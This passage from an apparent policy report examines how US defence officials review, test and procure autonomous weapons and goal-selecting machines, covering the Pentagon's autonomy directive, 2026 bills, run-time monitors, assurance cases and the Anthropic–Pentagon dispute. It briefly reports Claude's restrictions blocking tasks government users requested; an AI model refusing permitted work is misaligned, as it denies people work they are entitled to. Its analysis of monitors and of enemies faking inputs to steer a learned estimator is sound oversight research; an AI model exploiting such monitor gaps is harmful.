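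Neither list contains a pass mark. The officials verify that tests assess the weapon's reliability to a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended attack, but they must decide for themselves how many failures are too many. The Directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as removing all risk by never attacking. One figure for every weapon would make little sense, since jamming the wrong radar has very different consequences from sinking the wrong ship. But without a figure for the particular weapon, two officials could reasonably disagree about whether 299 test runs without a failure, which show a failure rate below about 1 in 100, are enough. The research under secretary is responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the Pentagon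 may have unpublished figures.

There is also some doubt about how closely programmes follow the AI principles. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that AI projects, including weapons, do not always follow the department's guidelines closely. The projects surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and countering camouflage. This is a reason to want more than a promise at the second gate, although it does not show that any of these projects passed a senior review without meeting the AI item.

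### The waiver for urgent need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent military need. Any one of the three under secretaries, or the vice chairman, may request a waiver. The Directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

A waiver can remove every item in the two lists, including the legal reviews. But the services must separately conduct legal reviews and test their weapons, and the waiver does not cover those duties. A weapon fielded under a waiver should therefore still come with test results and a legal opinion, even though the three officials never agreed to it. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

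### What changed in 2023

The first version of the Directive, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012, required testing and training to "ensure" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons functioned as anticipated. Since 2023, testing and training have had to "provide sufficient confidence" of this. No test programme could ensure it, since even 2,995 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000. The new wording seems weaker, because an official who could not honestly sign the old sentence might sign the new one, but it is closer to what evidence can support, provided that somebody decides how much confidence is sufficient and writes it down.

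The 2023 text also widened the exemptions. It added one for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and it allowed a weapon in one place to defend a base or ship in another through a network. It established the working group and added the AI principles, which the Pentagon had adopted in 2020. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the chairman as the military's approving official. The definitions now refer to an "operator" instead of a "human operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person.

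### What is known about reviews in practice

The Pentagon has published no list of the weapons that have gone through the senior review, and the Directive does not require one. Outsiders cannot tell how many weapons the officials have approved or refused, how long the reviews took, or how often a service decided that an exemption applied. The lack of public cases is weak evidence about any of this, because the public record would look the same whether the services had submitted almost nothing or the officials had approved a dozen secret weapons.

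Congress should know somewhat more, because the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to send the congressional defence committees periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Those reports could show how much the review restrains anyone, but the public debate about changing the review has mostly gone on without them.

### The order to revise the Directive

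On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the Directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, whom it calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to issue it, until 3 September, and required a further review every year. No update had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest that outsiders can read, though the Pentagon could have issued a newer one without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which is attached to the memorandum and not to the Directive.

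*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the order as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. The memorandum gives few details of what the new Directive should include. It calls for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

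The memorandum's term "steerable" could matter for machines that choose their own goals. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that the system pursues a given set of objectives. A patrol vessel that abandons its survey for anything that transmits a distress signal is not steerable in this sense, whether or not it is armed. An update that applied this definition could require the senior officials to examine how an armed vessel chooses its tasks, but the memorandum does not oblige the Pentagon to add such a requirement.

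The White House argues for speed because, it says, earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors deployed autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. The argument has some merit for software. A weapon needs new approval at both gates if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it substantially outside what the officials approved. An enemy who changes its jamming every few weeks may force such changes much faster than three senior officials can meet. Crews can also die during a delay if they have to do a dangerous job that a machine could have done.

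The Pentagon has not published how long senior reviews take, so it is harder to tell whether they cause much of the delay. Exemptions already let many weapons skip the review, and the Pentagon can waive it in an emergency. If the problem is frequent software changes, the Pentagon could approve a range of changes in advance and keep both stages of review.

Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for AI. This makes the senior review more important. A commander can be accountable for how a weapon is used without having any say in how much it was tested, and the review is the main point at which Pentagon officials outside the service that wants the weapon can reject it.

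The letter from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) sets out the main objections to a quick rewrite. Gallego warned that fewer safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questioned whether the Pentagon could analyse those risks properly in 90 days. He also warned that if an accident killed local civilians, a host government could withdraw the permission American forces need for bases and overflight. An adversary would therefore have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Gallego asked the Pentagon to say by 26 June whether it had studied this possibility and whether it had briefed its allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

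I think a service might underrate this risk when it reviews its own weapon, because it gets the benefit of fielding early, while the loss of a base would hurt every service and the country's diplomacy. That is a good argument for keeping the policy under secretary in the decision.

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons and regards national policy as no substitute for binding international law. It wants a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Better test results would not answer its objection to these weapons, which concerns who should make the decision to kill. Just Security, by contrast, argues that the Pentagon's existing definitions need updating but not an overhaul.

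### The bills in Congress

Three days after the memorandum, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced a bill that would put much of the review into law, so a defence secretary could no longer change those parts without Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) repeats most of the Directive's two lists but changes who checks them. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would do this alone before development, and would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding. The policy and acquisition under secretaries would lose their power to refuse. This would probably be faster, but would give the decision to the official who also leads the Pentagon's work on new technology.

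The bill is stricter in other ways. The first check would come before prototyping, and each verification would expire after three years. Weapons without a valid verification would need a new review, whether they had passed the old one or skipped it. The Pentagon would also have to report to Congress every year until 2037.

The bill tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by sorting weapons into two levels. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. These levels of risk could help officials decide which weapons deserve the most attention, but they do not specify what an operator of a Level 2 weapon must know, decide or approve.

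The bill's exceptions are also wider than the Directive's in places. The Directive exempts supervised weapons that intercept fast or massed attacks on bases or crewed platforms, whereas the bill would let them defend anything against such attacks, as long as the weapons target materiel. A new exception would cover weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The secretary would have to find, after a review, that such a weapon was safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, and then notify the defence committees. If any committee objected within 30 days, the exception would not apply. This exception treats human supervision as a means to safety, and a machine might someday be safer without it. Human Rights Watch would presumably reject that premise. The bill would still not cover unarmed platforms, so the original patrol vessel would not need this review either.

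The Senate's armed services committee finished its draft of the annual defence act on 10 June and included language that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill. The Republican majority accepted that language, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's text defines human judgement in more detail than the two risk levels do. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, with fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic it used to select targets, which would help testers tell whether a correct choice came from sound reasoning or luck.

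The committee also proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would begin to fill the gap in evidence about weapons after approval. The committee would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these systems work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. But the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With more duties and a third of the money, the office could easily complete the required reviews without examining the systems thoroughly.

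Other proposals would set different limits. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would put human oversight requirements into federal law. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes a bill that would prohibit three military uses of AI, including the launch of nuclear weapons. Another bill before the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. Because of the "or", a weapon that only identifies possible targets and waits for an operator to choose one would be autonomous under this bill, although it is semi-autonomous under the Directive.

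The House of Representatives passed its version of the defence act on 22 July. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee had included a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. In August, a second article in Just Security said the final act was increasingly likely to contain substantive measures on military AI. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on the House and Senate bills, though Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had differences to settle. None of this language was law yet, and provisions can change or disappear at this stage.

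The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also has a section headed "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels". Unlike the Directive's trigger, that heading does not mention weapons, so it could cover an unarmed patrol vessel.

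## What must the developer show?

The senior review leaves most evidence about goal selection to ordinary acquisition, and much of that evidence starts with the developer.

### Evidence that only the developer has

The developer must first list every goal the software can form, with the conditions for adopting and dropping each one. For the patrol vessel, the list includes the three tasks and any sub-goals they generate, such as circling a contact for a better view or waiting beside a damaged ship. An operator who does not know about the waiting sub-goal may think the vessel has broken down.

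The developer also has to explain how the software ranks these goals. If engineers set the values by hand, the developer can provide the numbers, such as the survey's 10 and the rescue's 40, and the reasons for them. If the software learned its priorities, the developer has to provide the training examples and the results of tests near the points where the software's choice changes.

Training data can reveal a fault before any test does. The robot arms that kept reaching for the first bowl had learned only from uninterrupted demonstrations, so a developer who knew this had reason to expect trouble with switching targets. The patrol vessel's developer should report where its recorded distress calls came from, how many were false and how many came at night. Officials can insist on this information only if the contract entitles them to it.

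The developer should also include known failures in its evidence, even those it thinks it has fixed. If engineers once had to stop the vessel from chasing a navigation beacon, testers should check whether it also chases other fixed transmitters. A company competing for the next contract has an incentive to leave such failures out.

### Limiting the goals in advance

One way to constrain the software is to put a small checker between the part that proposes goals and the planner that carries them out. The checker passes a proposed goal only if it belongs to a set of permitted goals. Otherwise, the vessel keeps its current goal. If the vessel starts with a permitted goal, it will always have one, because its goal changes only when the checker passes a new one. This proof holds however the software proposes goals, even if it uses a neural network that nobody understands.

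The permitted set can also depend on circumstances. Suppose the vessel burns 2 litres of fuel per nautical mile and must keep 15 litres in reserve. A ship in distress is 15 miles away, and harbour is 25 miles beyond it. The 40-mile trip and the reserve require 2 × 40 + 15 = 95 litres, so a vessel with 100 litres may go. If the ship were 20 miles away, with harbour still 25 miles beyond it, the total would be 105 litres and the checker would reject the rescue.

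This rule complicates the proof, because a goal that was permissible an hour ago may no longer be permissible. The checker therefore has to re-examine the current goal as well as examine new ones, and the developer has to prove that the vessel can still get home whenever the checker rejects every other goal.

Engineers can check more complicated rules with a model checker, a program that explores every state of a simplified model. If the model has three tasks, a radio link that works or doesn't, enough fuel or too little, and three kinds of contact, it has only 36 states. The program follows every possible move between them, then either confirms that a vessel low on fuel never starts a survey or produces a sequence of steps in which one does.

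The model is small enough to check because it leaves out almost everything about the sea. Its "low fuel" state is only as reliable as the fuel gauge. The developer also needs evidence that the real software matches the model and that every goal must pass the checker before it reaches the planner.

Even a perfect checker would accept a rescue prompted by a faked distress call, because rescue is a permitted task. The proof also doesn't apply to limits that exist only in operating instructions. According to Just Security, both design and standard procedure keep Anduril's Altius drones under close human control. The developer might prove something about the design, but the procedure works only if people follow it.

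### Handing over to a simpler controller

A run-time monitor can restrict what the vessel does in pursuit of a permitted goal. In the well-known Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a capable controller that is too complicated to verify fully normally runs the machine. A second controller is simple enough to verify but can do only something basic, such as stop the vessel. A small, verified switch selects which controller runs.

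The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still keep the vessel safe if the complicated one stayed in charge until the next check. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

Suppose the vessel must stay at least 200 metres from other ships, and the simple controller stops it. For a stationary ship straight ahead, control passes to the simple controller when the measured distance d falls to

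d = 200 + vt + v²/(2a) + e

Here v is the highest speed the vessel could reach before it starts to slow, t is the time until the next check plus the delay before the engines respond, a is the rate at which it slows, and e is the largest error in the measured distance. At 10 metres per second, with t at 2 seconds, a at 0.5 metres per second squared and e at 15 metres, the switch happens at 335 metres. At 5 metres per second, it happens at 250 metres. To keep control from switching back and forth, the monitor might return it only beyond 400 metres.

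The proof depends on the ship ahead staying still. If that ship approaches at 5 metres per second, it will cover 110 metres in the 22 seconds before the patrol vessel stops, which raises the switching distance to 445 metres, and it will keep approaching after that. The simple controller would then need to turn away, which is harder to verify than stopping, and a controller for an aeroplane could not rely on stopping at all.

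Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM International's F3269, whose first edition in 2017 covered uncrewed aircraft. It allows a complex function to operate without full verification if better-assured components monitor it and can take over. A navy could use this structure for a boat, but it would have to work out its own safe limits and recovery manoeuvres.

A limit on distance suits a machine that chooses its own goals because it can apply whatever the vessel is trying to do. Engineers then don't need a separate proof of collision avoidance for each of the six switches between tasks. But the vessel cannot help a ship while staying 200 metres away from it, so the monitor has to allow a closer approach during a rescue. The monitor then depends on the goal-selection software to report when a rescue is under way. If that software wrongly classifies a fishing boat as a ship in distress,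 the monitor will let the vessel come within 200 metres of it. A second limit, such as 20 metres at very low speed, could apply to every task and prevent the worst outcomes.

A monitor also can't check whether a rescue was the right choice unless it can tell real distress from false. If engineers had a simple, verified component that could do this, they would use it to choose the task in the first place.

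DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme to develop assurance for machines with learned components. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, existing safety standards were mainly for systems with a person in the loop, and existing methods assumed that a system stops learning once deployed. The programme aimed to produce publicly available tools and to achieve "continual assurance", in which engineers assure a system provisionally at the design stage, then keep monitoring and updating that assurance during operation.

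In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues described a demonstration under the programme in which a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft. Their design followed the ASTM standard and used several different monitors to detect danger. It kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. This is good evidence that monitors can guard against a flawed learned component when engineers can measure the danger, as they can with an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line. It is much weaker evidence that monitors can guard against a bad choice between a survey and a rescue.

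### An assurance case for the patrol vessel

An assurance case combines these techniques with test results in one argument. Suppose the developer's top claim is that the unarmed vessel can choose between its three tasks without unacceptable risk, by day, in moderate seas, inside its patrol area. Five claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The vessel adopts only the three permitted tasks | Proof about the checker | No goal can bypass the checker |
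| It keeps a safe distance during every task | Proof of the switching rule and trials of stopping distance | The radar detects other ships in time |
| The task values reflect what the navy wants | A review by naval officers of the crossover at 0.25 | Those officers speak for the eventual users |
| The software estimates the chance of real distress accurately | Tests on recorded calls that the developer has not seen | Calls on missions resemble the recorded ones |
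| After a switch, the vessel carries out the new task | At least 299 clean runs for each of the six switches | The runs reflect the conditions of real missions |

The top claim depends on all five supporting claims. If officials have 95% confidence in each, their confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%, because the five 5% doubts could add up to 25%.

The claim about estimating distress is the weakest. Engineers can prove properties of the checker and measure how quickly the vessel stops, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on who is transmitting. Suppose that in peacetime the software gives 100 calls an estimate of 0.4, and 40 of them are genuine. If an enemy adds 100 fakes that sound the same, only 40 of the 200 calls are genuine. The estimate should then be 0.2, which is below the crossover, so the vessel should continue its survey. But the software still gives each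 call an estimate of 0.4, so the vessel abandons the survey.

More peacetime recordings would not solve this problem. The developer could require an operator's confirmation whenever the radio link works, or cap the number of unconfirmed calls the vessel answers in a day. Either measure would limit the harm without improving the estimate. The developer could also narrow the top claim to waters where nobody is faking calls. The commander would then have to judge whether an enemy has started faking them.

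Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building such cases. AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, covers a single component that uses machine learning. Its six stages are setting the component's scope, writing its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. For the patrol vessel's distress estimator, the data stage would require the developer to show that the recordings were relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The developer would struggle to show completeness if the recordings included no faked calls.

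SACE, which the York group published the following year, covers the whole autonomous system. It starts with the operating context and the scenarios that could cause harm, then works through the safe operating concept, requirements, design, failures and verification. One of its eight stages deals with what happens when the system leaves the context it was designed for, as the patrol vessel might if night fell during a rescue. These methods make it harder to skip a question, but people still have to decide how much risk to accept.

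### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case (an assurance case about safety) had missed serious dangers. Many of the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

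Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, warns more generally that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wants them to look for ways the system could cause harm. The risk of bias is greater when the developer makes the argument, because the developer wants to sell the system.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the equipment write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study assurance and also defend safety cases, want authors to record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and then either answer each one or openly accept the remaining doubt. For the patrol vessel, one defeater is that an enemy can imitate distress calls.

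Defenders of assurance cases can also point out that a developer who submits many test reports instead may be just as biased, and that the bias is harder to find when nobody has written down the argument. This seems right, but a written argument helps expose bias only if a reader has the time and incentive to attack it. A developer could easily list a dozen defeaters that it already knows how to answer. At least some defeaters should come from people whose job is to find faults, such as testers with data the developer has never seen.

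### May a developer declare its product unfit for a use?

A good assurance case also identifies uses that the evidence doesn't support. The patrol vessel's developer might warn that it has too few recordings of night rescues to make any claim about how the vessel performs in them. Officials could then pay for more tests, accept the risk or keep the vessel in harbour at night. The developer could go further and prohibit night rescues in the contract. In 2026, such a restriction led to a bitter dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude.

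Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither enforce them through the software nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

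On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy. In an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told them to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully follow human intentions.

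In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that AI was not ready for one of the two prohibited uses, fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human in the loop (Amodei, 2026). He called partly autonomous weapons vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that such weapons could not exercise the judgement of professional troops and that the guardrails they needed did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

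This is a developer's claim about an operating envelope, but the statement gives no failure rate or test result to support it. An assurance official would want to know which targets Claude misidentified, how often, and in what conditions. Still, a supplier doesn't usually have to prove that a system fails. Whoever wants to use it in a weapon should produce evidence that it works. Amodei's objection to surveillance rested mostly on democratic values and outdated law, so test results would not have settled the whole dispute.

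Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February, and Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The Pentagon offered new wording. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reported that Anthropic said this wording had made "virtually no progress" on either use. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

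The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered officials to remove its products within 180 days. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

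### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is about who decides how to fight. Voters can hold a president, but not a software company, responsible for a war. AFPI, a policy institute that filed a brief supporting the government, objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander with ten AI products might have to understand ten contracts.

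Michael also raised a practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. The California court found that this "approval role" came from Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions, but a commander under fire would reasonably want neither the limit nor the call. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked the questioning to the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

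Anthropic's best argument is that developers know things about their models that customers don't. In a January email, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. The company had disclosed its terms from the start, and the Pentagon had approved Claude for sensitive work while they were in force. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could buy another model, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help with the transition. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon has said it did not intend to use Claude for either restricted purpose. If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice, though officials could reply that they were defending a principle.

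Their disagreement is partly about the difference between law and policy. Only policy requires the senior review, so the Pentagon can change or waive it. An "any lawful use" clause therefore leaves the reliability of a weapon to the Pentagon's own processes. People who trust those processes will see little need for a supplier's limit, but others may want a second safeguard because the strategy treats testing as a source of blockers.

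### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand and had misused the supply chain risk law. That law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

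Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access, change or shut it down. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version, which must then replace the old one completely. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

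A week later, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). This law is broader, and Bot Mutiny explains that the majority read it to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions.

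The majority answered the point about static models by noting that the Pentagon needs new versions and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had also stopped it more than once from doing tasks government users requested. In one such case, Lin found that a health agency had been using the commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Pentagon tests could reveal unwanted refusals in a new version, but the strategy's 30-day target leaves little time to look for them.

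Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges at the hearing in May described AI models as unpredictable and as a "black box". They treated this as a reason for the Pentagon to be wary of the supplier. Anthropic gave much the same reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons.

The ruling does not forbid developers to warn their customers. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. A developer could therefore accept "any lawful use" and still state in writing that the evidence does not support a particular use. Officials could not later claim that they had not been warned, but they would keep the decision and could ignore the warning.

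Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. In its request for a rehearing by the full court, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Some developers might leave awkward limitations out of their assurance cases if they come to fear the label.

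Anthropic filed that request on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the broader law remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

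## What must acquisition officials secure before they accept a system?

A developer may know a system's weaknesses but have no duty to reveal them. Acquisition officials can create that duty in the contract, and they have the most power to do so before signing, while companies are still competing for the work. Before accepting the system, they need requirements that testers can check, access to the evidence behind the developer's claims, and a decision by the right official to accept the remaining risks.

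### Turning "sensible goals" into requirements

Suppose the navy's contract requires the patrol vessel to "pursue sensible goals", and the vessel leaves its survey to answer a faint call that turns out to be a hoax. The developer argues that answering was sensible, given the information the software had. The navy replies that any captain would have ignored the call. No measurement could settle the dispute, because the contract doesn't specify the situation, the right choice in it or how often the vessel may choose wrongly.

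The navy could instead write these requirements, for daylight and moderate seas inside the patrol area:

- When the vessel receives a genuine distress call and has enough fuel to help, it turns towards the caller within two minutes in at least 90% of cases.
- When it receives a false call, it continues its survey in at least 90% of cases.
- Within three minutes of any change of task, its movements match the task in its log in at least 99% of cases.
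- Whenever the radio link works, it reports a change of task to the operator within ten seconds, with the estimate that prompted the change.
- If the distress estimator fails, the vessel continues its current task and alerts the operator.

The first two requirements only work together, because a vessel could meet the first by answering every call or the second by ignoring every call. A single accuracy figure would hide this problem. If 95 calls in 100 are false, a vessel that ignores every call is right 95% of the time.

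Even a vessel that meets both requirements may disappoint the navy if most calls are false. With 10 genuine calls and 190 false ones, a vessel that only just complies answers 9 genuine calls and 19 false ones, so about two-thirds of its diversions are wasted. The navy should decide before signing whether it would accept that many wasted diversions.

The third requirement would catch the fault in the robot arms that kept reaching for the first bowl.

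The contract also has to specify how much evidence is enough. To show with 95% confidence that the vessel misses fewer than 1 genuine call in 10, testers need 29 calls with no misses, or 61 with at most two. The shorter test is cheaper, but a vessel that misses only 1 call in 20 would pass it just 23% of the time, compared with 41% for the longer test. A developer will care about these odds as much as about the 90% requirement, and the test is much easier to agree on before a vessel has failed it.

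Some choices are harder to write rules for, such as which of two sinking ships to help. The navy could show 200 of these situations to five experienced officers, keep the ones where at least four agree, and require the vessel to make the same choice in 90% of them. This would compare the software with people whose judgement the navy already trusts. But the test would repeat any mistake the officers share, and it wouldn't cover situations where they disagree.

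The Pentagon first funded its Maven programme without well-defined requirements in order to get new capabilities quickly, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Maven uses machine learning to find potential targets in imagery for people to assess. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to account for weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

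### Access to the data and the model

The Department of Defense manual on operational tests requires the programme manager to get testers the training data and model specifications. It also tells test organisations to help shape the contract and lists what they should seek, including the model's structure and trained parameters, the settings the developer used in training, safety documents, and access to the developer's own computing environment.

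The manual requires that the independent test set share no examples with the training data, and testers cannot confirm this without having the training data. They might test the patrol vessel on recordings its software had already learned from, and so overestimate how well it handles new ones. They would also find it harder to notice that the developer had almost no calls recorded at night.

Without the trained model, testers can watch the vessel turn but cannot easily measure its estimates above and below the 0.25 crossover. The manual's list therefore also includes software emulations, which imitate the vessel's hardware so that its software can run ashore. An emulation might process thousands of simulated calls overnight.

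The programme manager must also arrange with the test organisations for a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. If the contract and test plan leave this out, the data may end up with the developer, who could tune the software to it, or with a programme office that badly wants the vessel to pass. The score would look the same but would no longer predict how the vessel handles new calls.

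The programme manager must also plan for upkeep. They must consider whether the programme can build data pipelines (regular supplies of new data) to update the AI as missions change, and address the danger that data the system meets in operation will degrade its behaviour. If the patrol vessel's contract doesn't cover new recordings, the navy will have to negotiate for them later with the only company that can retrain the software.

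The navy needs the right to use the data as well as access to it. Testers might be free to inspect the distress recordings while the navy has no right to copy them, share them with an ally or give them to another company for retraining. Under the manual, the programme manager should therefore secure both the data and the data rights. GAO reports that officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share a damage-assessment model's outputs with state and federal partners because they had not obtained certain rights when they awarded the contract.

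Rights and licences can also decide whether a system is affordable. Proposals to the Army for targeting software on its XM-30 combat vehicle priced licences at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Across the fleet, this would have cost more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected these terms and is looking for cheaper ones.

Developers have reasons to resist handing over their data. It may have taken years to collect, and a navy that can give it to a rival is a less attractive customer. Letting testers work inside the developer's computing environment is a reasonable compromise for testing because they don't need to take a copy, but it is a poor arrangement for upkeep because the navy could lose everything if the company failed or left the market. Some of the more experienced officials told GAO that the government should prioritize owning data over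 acquiring algorithms.

Buyers can also make a supplier easier to replace. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) describes standards the Air Force published in July 2026 that separate mission software from safety-critical flight systems and let autonomy software move between aircraft. A navy with a similar standard could replace the patrol vessel's goal-selection software and keep its steering and run-time monitor. It would still have to test the new combination, especially how it switches between tasks.

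The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because test procedures for them are immature. This leaves a large gap for machines that choose their own goals. The manual's duties would apply if the vessel learned to recognise distress from labelled recordings, but not if it learned by trial and error when to abandon a survey. The contract would have to set out the duties for that kind of learning.

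### Rating a risk

No contract removes every hazard, so somebody has to accept the risk that remains. The Pentagon rates hazards using the military standard MIL-STD-882E, whose current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, lists risk acceptance as the seventh of eight steps in the process, after engineers have reduced the risk and verified the reduction.

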